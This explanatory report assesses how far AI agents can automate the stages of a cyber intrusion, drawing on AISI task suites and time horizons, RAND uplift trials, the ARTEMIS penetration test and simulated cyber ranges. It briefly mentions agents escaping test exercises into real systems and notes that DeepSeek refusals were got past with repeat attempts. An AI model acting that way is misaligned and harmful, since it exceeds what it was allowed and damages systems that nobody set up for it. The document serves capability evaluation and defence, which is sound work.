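# Which stages of a cyber intrusion AI agents can automate

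## The stages of an intrusion and what it means to automate one

A cyber intrusion is an outsider's unauthorised entry into an organisation's computer systems. Spies break in to read documents, and criminals to steal data they can sell or to lock systems and demand payment. A serious intrusion is usually a campaign, a planned series of actions that may last hours or months. For most of the history of computing, people made the decisions in a campaign and used software for the repetitive parts. Since 2025, attackers and security testers have begun handing some of those decisions to AI agents, programs that choose their own next step. How much of a campaign an agent can carry out without a person depends on what the campaign involves and on what counts as "without a person".

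### An intrusion at an invented company

Pellworth Medical is a fictional firm that sells hospital equipment. It has 300 employees, a public website, a staff email system and an internal network with a database of customer contracts that a rival would pay to see.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out what systems Pellworth has and where they may be weak. Next comes exploitation, which means using a weakness to gain access or control. If it works, the attacker has a foothold, a first point of access inside the network. This is often a machine that holds nothing of value, such as an old server that handles job applications. The contracts are on another machine, so the attacker needs lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. The attacker also wants persistence, the ability to keep access even if Pellworth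 restarts its machines, changes its passwords or cleans up after a suspected breach. Exfiltration means taking data, here the contracts, out of the victim's network.

Attackers don't always follow these stages in order. After gaining a foothold, an attacker returns to reconnaissance, because the inside of a network looks very different from the outside. Some attackers secure persistence within minutes of breaking in. An attacker who only wants to stop Pellworth's deliveries may never exfiltrate anything.

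Security professionals mostly describe intrusions with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its two main layers, tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal, or the "why" of an action, and a technique is the "how". The current edition, dated 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company and cloud networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Older publications give 14 tactics because MITRE split "defense evasion" in two in April 2026. The five stages cover most of the 15 tactics, roughly as follows.

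| Stage | Nearest ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance, Discovery |
| Exploitation | Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation |
| Lateral movement | Lateral Movement, Credential Access |
| Persistence | Persistence, Command and Control |
| Exfiltration | Collection, Exfiltration |
| No single stage | Resource Development (preparation), Stealth and Defense Impairment (throughout), Impact (damage) |

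MITRE treats its tactics as unordered and does not expect every intrusion to include them all, whereas Lockheed Martin's older Cyber Kill Chain puts its phases in a fixed order. MITRE's descriptions also help explain why two of the stages are harder than they sound. MITRE notes under *Lateral Movement* that attackers often have to pass through several systems and accounts to reach their target. *Persistence* includes keeping access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions, so a test that lasts one afternoon can show that an attacker set up a way back in, but gives little evidence that it would still work a month later.

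### Agents, scaffolds and the loop

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. By itself, it can explain an error message to an attacker but cannot act on Pellworth's server. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no widely accepted definition. They note that OpenAI emphasizes independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and tools.

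*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the loop an AI agent follows. The model makes a plan, selects a tool (such as a web browser or a program that runs code), carries out the action, evaluates the outcome and then decides what to do next. It may also store notes for later. By repeating this loop, an agent can carry out dozens of actions in a row with no human input.

The scaffold is the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, predicts that scaffolds will become the main thing separating the most dangerous attackers from the rest, because a good one lets a model link the stages of an attack. Every test therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. A success shows that the pair can do the task, but a failure may only mean that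 the scaffold was poor.

A loop suits this kind of work because much of an intrusion is trial and error. Most attempts fail, but the computer responds at once, and even a refusal often gives a clue about what to try next. Older attack software followed fixed steps, and a person had to rewrite the rules when the target differed from what its makers had expected. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) explains that an agent revises its actions as results come in. It can also keep trying without getting bored. It usually stops when it reaches its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, which reflects how much computing its user is willing to pay for.

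The advantage shrinks where feedback is slow or failure has serious consequences. An attacker can't find out today whether access will survive next week's password change, and on a network with a watchful security team, a hundred failed attempts may give the attacker away. Agents may also stick to a bad plan or lose track of something they found an hour earlier. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists planning errors and lost context as the main failures of offensive agents.

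### Four degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, the operator (the person who directs the attack) asks a model to explain a puzzling response from Pellworth's website and does everything else by hand.

At the next degree of automation, a person sets each task and the agent chooses the actions to complete it. The operator tells an agent to find out which of Pellworth's systems face the internet, reads the result and sets the next task. According to Guru and colleagues, the step up to this degree, from a model that advises to a model that operates, set apart the highest-risk attacker they studied.

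At the next level up, the agent goes from task to task by itself but stops at a few points for a person to approve key decisions, perhaps before it enters the contracts database and again before it sends any data out of the network.

At the highest degree nobody intervenes. The stage, or the whole campaign, runs unattended: no human decision falls between its start and its end.

Other scales divide the range differently. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) has five, and its critical distinction is between a person who approves every action and a person who sets limits in advance, watches, and can stop the agent. The second kind of oversight is hard to place on any scale. If an operator watches an agent for three hours, ready to stop it, but never does, the run was unattended in the sense that nobody intervened,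 yet it was still supervised.

A useful rule for grading real cases comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, which grades each event by the authority the agent exercised rather than the maximum its maker advertises. An agent that could run alone, but that an operator steered all day, therefore counts as directed. This matters when reading claims about whole classes of tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* places 39 of 47 offensive systems at its Level 3, where systems largely operate without human approval, but that rating describes how researchers designed the systems, not how often they succeed.

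The other rule is to look at what people did before the run started, because a wholly unattended run can still depend on days of human preparation. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the security of its own research systems in three ways that took different amounts of human time to set up. Pointing a commercial coding agent at the source code took the least, an autonomous agent that probed the running system took more, and work led by a human researcher took the most.

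Even a careful ladder reduces several dimensions of autonomy to one scale. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) identifies at least five: how long the task lasts, how many kinds of action the agent may take, how open its environment is, how much authority it holds, and whether it can create further agents. An agent that works unattended for ten minutes on one test machine would be on the top rung of the ladder above, and so would one that works unattended for a week across thirty companies.

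### Can do, can do reliably, can chain, can go unnoticed

The claim that AI can now do lateral movement may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that an agent can complete a stage, meaning it has done so at least once, even if only in one of twenty tries.

An agent's reliability at a stage is its success rate, which is meaningful only for a given kind of target and a given budget. The rate an attacker needs depends on whether they want a particular target. An agent that breaks in one time in twenty is of little use to someone who wants only Pellworth's contracts, but a criminal who doesn't care which company pays can aim it at 400 firms and expect about 20 break-ins.

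Completing all the stages in sequence is harder than completing any one alone, because the risk of failure accumulates. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of the five stages 80% of the time, and failures at different stages are independent. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The agent also has to recall correctly what it learned during reconnaissance, even after moving through three machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that agents fail more often as tasks get longer.

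Retries make success much more likely. If the same agent can try each stage up to three times, it clears a given stage more than 99% of the time and the whole chain about 96% of the time. This is a large part of why loops are so effective on unmonitored networks.

Doing all this without being caught is a separate claim. Suppose Pellworth now has a security team, and each attempt, whether it succeeds or not, has a one-in-ten chance of alerting that team, which then throws the intruder out. With the same three tries per stage, the agent's chance of finishing drops from 96% to about 51%. Every number here is invented, and real failures are not independent of each other, but retries are still riskier on a defended network, one where tools or people can detect an attack and respond to it, because each retry is another chance to be caught. A success rate from an undefended network therefore can't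 simply be applied to a defended one.

### What "90% automated" can mean

Reports on AI-run attacks often give a single percentage for how much of the work was automated. Suppose an operator and an agent spend ten hours attacking Pellworth and take 2,000 actions, each one a command, a query or a file opened. During that time, the operator or the agent has to make ten decisions that shape the campaign, such as which weakness to use, whether to risk a second server, which data to take and when to stop.

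| Measure | Agent | Operator | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Working time | 6 hours | 4 hours | 60% |
| Decisions | 2 | 8 | 20% |

The campaign is 90% automated by share of actions, 60% by share of working time and 20% by share of decisions. All three figures are correct, but each measure has a drawback. A clumsier agent that needed 3,800 actions for the same result would raise its share of actions to 95%. An agent that worked twice as fast would finish the same work in three hours, and its share of working time would fall to 43%. The share of decisions comes closest to what most people want to know, but it depends on someone's judgement about which choices count as decisions. The best-known figure in the field is the 80–90% that Anthropic gave for an espionage campaign in 2025. Bengio and colleagues restate it as a share of the "effort", *BlueSTAR* (2026)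 as a share of "the work", and Csernatoni and Pawlak as a share of "the operation".

### Kinds of evidence

Skill tests are self-contained puzzles with a known solution. They give clear success rates for single abilities, but a real network may not have a solution to find. A cyber range is a simulated network for attack and defence exercises. AISI gives an agent a goal on one, such as finding a protected piece of data, and lets it work alone over many steps. Ranges can show whether an agent chains stages together, but they reveal little about detection unless something on the network is trying to detect the agent. Accidents during safety tests, in which an agent gets out of its exercise and into a real system, show what agents can do to networks that nobody set up for them, but they are few and unplanned, so they yield no success rate. Reports of actual attacks involve real victims and defenders,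 but they reflect only what the investigators could see. For example, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, chosen because their records were detailed enough to map onto ATT&CK. That sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic missed and attackers who used other companies' models. Counts of attacks across a country or an industry can show that the total is rising, but they seldom reveal whether an agent, a conventional script or a person carried out the attacks.

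## Tests of single skills, on agents and on people

Many skill tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player has to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Human hackers have competed at them for decades, and AI testers adopted them because they are easy to grade. The tester sets up a small target with a weakness, such as a website that mishandles what users type into its search box, and puts the flag where only someone who has exploited the weakness can read it. The tester then only has to check whether the agent returned the right string, which makes it practical to run the same task many times on many models and compare the results.

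The tasks mainly test exploitation. An agent does some reconnaissance, because it has to study the program or server, but the tester has already picked the target and made sure that it has a flaw. The task usually ends when the agent finds the flag, so it doesn't measure whether the agent could have moved to another machine or kept its access for a week. An agent with a perfect score could probably break into the old job-applications server at Pellworth Medical, the fictional firm, if someone directed it there. The score doesn't measure whether the agent would pick that server out of hundreds or find the contracts afterwards.

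### AISI's suite

AISI has tested models since 2023 and now has 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the levels by human experience. The easiest tasks suit someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. The security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the harder tasks, which include working out what a program does without its source code, attacking cryptography, and writing exploits for flaws in how software handles memory.

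In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and before April 2025 no model could complete an expert one. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives slightly later AISI figures for expert tasks: 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 passed 99% of its attempts at practitioner level, and every leading model had solved all the basic tasks since at least February.

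These scores are averages over five attempts at each task, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). The 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons with older models has only eight expert tasks, so solving one more or one fewer moves the expert score by about 12 points. The average also doesn't distinguish a model that solves every expert task in 70% of attempts from one that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Retrying would help an attacker much more with the first model.

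### From pass rates to time horizons

The four levels are too coarse for tracking progress month by month, so AISI also converts its results into time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains the method:

1. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. For over a third of the tasks it timed people doing them, and for the others it relies on experts' guesses.
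2. It runs a model on all the tasks and stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens.
3. It looks at how the model's success rate falls as the human time gets longer, and fits a curve to the pattern.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve passes 80%. That time is the model's horizon.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI expects it to succeed on 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in the suite. The agent's own working time doesn't affect the horizon, so the model may work for longer than 16 minutes.

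AISI then plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Leaving any single model out of the fit keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a research non-profit, measures software engineering in a similar way, and its data give a doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later had horizons well above both of AISI's trend lines.

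At that point the method began to fail. The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token cap. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, AISI needs tasks long enough for the model to fail fairly often. If it hardly ever fails, a true horizon of 15 hours would produce much the same results as one of 150, so AISI's error bars for the two models extend very far upward. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all.

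Token budgets affect measured success rates far more than testers assumed until late 2025. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual. Success rates rose for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more from the extra tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so small further gains on a hard task become expensive. Still, the runs cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

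Later figures show that the cap had greatly shortened the measured horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, puts the horizon of the best models at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A trend that much steeper would, for example, shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three. The gap is partly because the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

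The direction of the trend is clear, but its speed is much less certain because neither July figure is very solid. Fourteen hours is longer than the longest task AISI described in May, so it probably rests on extrapolation. Two hours looks strangely short, since models of the same generation solved tasks of eight hours or more under the same cap. The fit covers the whole suite, so failures on shorter tasks may be lowering the estimate. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. It also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

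### People with chatbots, and an agent by itself

AISI commissioned RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, to study how much AI models help people, which an agent's pass rate doesn't show. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting randomised trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people. Half of them could use leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone faced three series of linked challenges that covered network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

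Access to AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them. The results don't prove that chatbots were useless, because a trial of this size, split into several skill levels, can easily miss a moderate benefit. The 18-point gain would be large if it were real.

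AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people enough basic knowledge or confidence to start but didn't get them through the whole chain. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but neither difference was significant. Refusals were also an obstacle. Half of the people with AI access had a model decline a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups.

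RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

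The retest used newer models than the trial and ran them in a loop with tools, whereas the trial participants had typed questions into a chatbot and carried out the answers by hand. RAND did not test the two changes separately, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Either way, the chatbot users were limited largely by their own ability to act on advice, and an agent removes that limit. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what technically trained people with chatbots could not do in 2025.

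Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model find and use the progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. An organisation that cleans up only partly after a break-in could therefore make the next one easier. It also means that at least one run did not start from an untouched system. Nobody was monitoring or defending the targets, and the researchers want future tests to include defenders who can fight back.

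In a large competition, experienced teams gained a lot from using AI agents and less skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 capture-the-flag challenges. This was the company's own analysis of a contest, not a randomised trial, so the teams with agents may have differed from the rest in other ways. The result differs from RAND's on who benefits, but the two are compatible. Novices may lose time when they have to steer an agent through a contest and judge what it produces, and gain most when the agent needs hardly any steering, as in RAND's retest.

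### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a university network

Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, have no guarantee that a flaw exists. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares agents and people on the same penetration test of a large American university's live computer science network, which has about 8,000 machines. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, hired ten professionals at $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The agents got the same kind of starting machine and access.

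The team also built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor model keeps a task list and starts helper agents, each with instructions for its job. A separate module checks that a finding is real before ARTEMIS submits it. ARTEMIS can work for many hours because it regularly summarises its progress and clears its memory, whereas simpler scaffolds stop early. The researchers ran it once with GPT-5 in every role, and once with a mixture of models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers. They counted only the first ten hours of each 16-hour run.

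Each finding earned points for how severe the flaw was and for how hard it was to find and exploit, with a deduction for flaws that a participant had confirmed but not exploited.

| Place | Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four professionals | 7–13 | 100% | 65.0–90.0 |
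| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 4–6 | 83–100% | 39.0–53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 3–4 | 75–100% | 25.4–26.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Codex is OpenAI's programming agent, and CyAgent is a research scaffold. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and one research scaffold refused the task, and the third stalled during reconnaissance.

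The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its findings were generally more severe than those of the professional who came first, but the winner's were much harder to find and exploit. The winner had also studied the outside of the network before the official start. Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but $18 is the price of the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The mixed-model version, which came second, cost $59 an hour. So in late 2025, an agent that performed very well cost about as much as a person.

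The best evidence on scaffolds in these tests is a side experiment that ran GPT-5 on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from human competitions. The model scored 48.6% in the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. A good scaffold added almost nothing on short puzzles but a great deal on a large, messy network, where an agent has to keep track of many leads for hours. Capture-the-flag scores are therefore a poor guide to which pairing of model and scaffold would be dangerous in practice.

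ARTEMIS works through text commands and handled graphical interfaces poorly. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that let them take control of Windows machines through a web-based remote-control tool. ARTEMIS examined the same tool but reported only minor faults before moving on. It also made mistakes that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make, such as reporting a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Working through text commands was occasionally an advantage. One old server had a management page with encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to open it. The human testers gave up on that page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

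Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying strength about four flaws it had missed. It found each one at least once, which suggests that it could carry out the attacks but did not recognise where to look. A third difference from people, which matters more for whole campaigns, is that after a success the best professionals tended to go further into the network from their new position, while ARTEMIS tended to report the finding and move elsewhere. But ARTEMIS could pursue up to eight leads at once, while one of the top professionals noted a vulnerable server and never got back to it.

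Because the trial ran on a real network, it tested reconnaissance and exploitation better than any puzzle could, but it hardly tested the later stages of an intrusion. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. A researcher watched every agent run, and each combination of agent and model ran once.

The models in the 2025 ranking are also more than a year old. The best Cybench score that Lin and colleagues could cite was 55%. Mythos Preview has since become the first model to complete every Cybench task, according to Meserole's testimony to the US Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December 2026 two OpenAI models, tested without misuse filters, took over a simulated network on every completed run, though no route in had been planted. The 2025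 ranking therefore understates what agents can do today.

### Were the claims of spring 2026 overstated?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in cyber skills. It also set up Project Glasswing, a programme worth more than $100 million that gave selected organisations access to the model so they could repair important software first. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well and that its public release had caused no catastrophe. Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told Congress that the new abilities followed the existing trend.

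*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and distinguishes two skills that are both part of exploitation. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software, and exploit development means turning a known flaw into something that gives an attacker control.

Epoch AI found a real jump in exploit development. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal earlier because some of the early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and because scores on several of the benchmarks were so close to the maximum that a better model could not score noticeably higher. Harder benchmarks released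 later showed a gap between the two models.

An index of this kind combines benchmarks that are scored differently. Most score a single attempt, but OpenAI's internal ranges count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in one of every ten independent attempts would score 10% under the first rule and about 81% under the second. Some of the tasks are also impossible. In one set of 898 flaws, the makers estimate that only 60% to 70% allow the full attack, so Epoch AI rescaled the scores to treat 65% as perfect. It reports that the choice of ceiling has little effect on its results.

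The evidence on vulnerability discovery is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a very large amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in discovery is that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws matter, which saves a great deal of human checking.

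Meserole and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to. Meserole's evidence that progress was on trend comes from a software engineering benchmark and a series of earlier cases of AI finding flaws, and Epoch AI agrees that earlier models were already good at finding them. The jump Epoch AI measured is in exploit development, which Meserole doesn't address separately. Epoch AI's index is the more direct evidence on that skill, and it supports Anthropic's claim.

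### How far behind the open-weight models are

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and developers protect their public models with cyber safeguards, which are filters that block a model from helping with attacks. Neither control works on an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, alter it and run it on their own computers. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as the best open models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

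In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the narrow tasks. On AISI's simulated networks it did about as well as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

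The open models were much cheaper. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both solved every time. In the same comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. When AISI ran its tests, safeguards barely hindered the open models. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest estimate, from 16 October 2026. It puts the delay at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. That doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI uses its own index of benchmarks and AISI compares models on its own tasks. AISI had also warned that its figure gave little indication of how quickly open models would match the jump of spring 2026. In May, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of four months for AI abilities in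 general, so open models seem to lag further behind in hacking.

On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model six months behind the frontier, had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox. It used security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack needed one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to make.

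## Simulated company networks attacked from start to finish

A capture-the-flag task ends about where a real intruder would start exploring the network. AISI uses its cyber ranges to test what comes after that. The agent has to chain dozens of steps together and recover when one fails, without being told whether it is making progress.

AISI has published results from three of these ranges. Agents finished The Last Ones in April 2026 and Cooling Tower in May. On 1 December AISI reported that two models had beaten Zero Energy, which it had built to stay difficult for much longer.

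### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company. The agent surveys the network, then moves from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. The score is the number of steps completed, so a model that gets halfway scores 16 instead of zero.

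Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment in factories and power stations. It also contains ordinary office systems, where an agent can get stuck long before it reaches the industrial ones.

Both ranges are easier targets than a real company. AISI deliberately left a weak route for the models to find, so a solution was certain to exist. AISI also says that the agent starts inside the network, that nobody defends the network, that common defensive tools are missing, and that the agent faces no penalty for doing things that would set off alarms. At Pellworth Medical, the equivalent would be an attacker who already controls the old job-applications server, on a weekend when nobody is at work and the alarms are off.

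### Results in April and May 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, which implies that the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

An agent needs to be very reliable at each step to finish a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% to finish six in ten. Real steps vary widely in difficulty, so these figures are only rough, but they help explain why a modest improvement in a model can double the number of complete takeovers. The average number of steps completed changes more gradually, which makes it better for comparing models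 that rarely finish.

Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, getting stuck in the ordinary computing part. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release, so a test result may go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

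With only ten attempts, the improvement from three to six is uncertain. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result points in the same direction, though, which makes a real improvement more likely.

The count for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also changed. According to gentic.news, AISI first found that the model finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, but AISI's May post gives three and doesn't explain the difference. AISI may have tested another version, because The Decoder, describing the same series of results, calls the model GPT-5.5-Cyber. The change matters little, because a model that finishes three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Ten attempts are therefore too few to reliably rank models that finish The Last Ones two, three or six times.

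Even at a 30% success rate, an attacker who can retry unnoticed would have about an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five independent attempts.

### What a bigger token budget does

AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the ranges, 40 times the cap it uses for measuring time horizons. An agent needs many of these tokens to read the output of its commands, which adds up to far more text over a long attack than in a short puzzle.

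AISI plots the number of steps completed against the number of tokens used. According to The Decoder, the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early, while those for the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens. A flat curve means the agent is still working but no longer completing steps. This is probably because extra tokens allow more tries, which only help a model that has some chance of success. An agent that doesn't understand a step can use ten times as many tokens repeating the same mistake.

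AISI found that recent models gain the most from higher token limits, as they do on single tasks. The evidence for the oldest models is more limited, because AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only 10 million tokens. Several other models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million.

Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens. The three completions in April are therefore a low estimate of what the model could do on that network. An attacker could raise the token limit by spending more money, without any extra skill.

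### How AISI built Zero Energy

In April AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. Its attempt at a much harder test, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate parts of the network for office work, systems management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, which makes their accounts harder to steal. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic,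 and endpoint protection software automatically looks for suspicious activity on individual machines.

The biggest difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route to the goal in Zero Energy. AISI did its best to leave no way through, so an agent could have searched for days with nothing to find. This is closer to a real attacker's position, but it makes difficulty hard to measure, because only the designer of a planted route knows in advance that it works and roughly how hard each part is. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it can't say precisely by how much.

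The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI gave them no guidance beyond that objective. Thesis9 reports that they had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools.

### Every completed run succeeded

AISI reports that, of the three OpenAI models it tested, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The table gives the number of runs and the typical time and cost, as reported by Constantin and Zorz, who both draw on AISI's technical report.

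| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

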